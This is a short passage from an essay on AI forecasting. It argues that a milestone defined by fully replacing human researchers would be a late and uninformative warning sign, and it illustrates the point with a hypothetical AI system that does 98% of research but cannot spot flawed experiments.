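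A milestone based on replacing every researcher could also come too late to be much of a warning. Suppose a collection does 98% of AI research extremely fast but can't recognise a flawed experiment. If people did the remaining 2%, research could go almost 50 times as fast. Yet no company would dismiss its researchers, because without them the collection would soon fill its records with false results. The collection would not meet the forecasters' definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher, even though research would have accelerated far more than it has at Anthropic.

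Reaching the milestone wouldn't show how the company had done it either. A company might dismiss its researchers because it had built an AGI, or because it had finally added a good error-checker to a set of limited systems. Someone would have to test each system separately to find out which.
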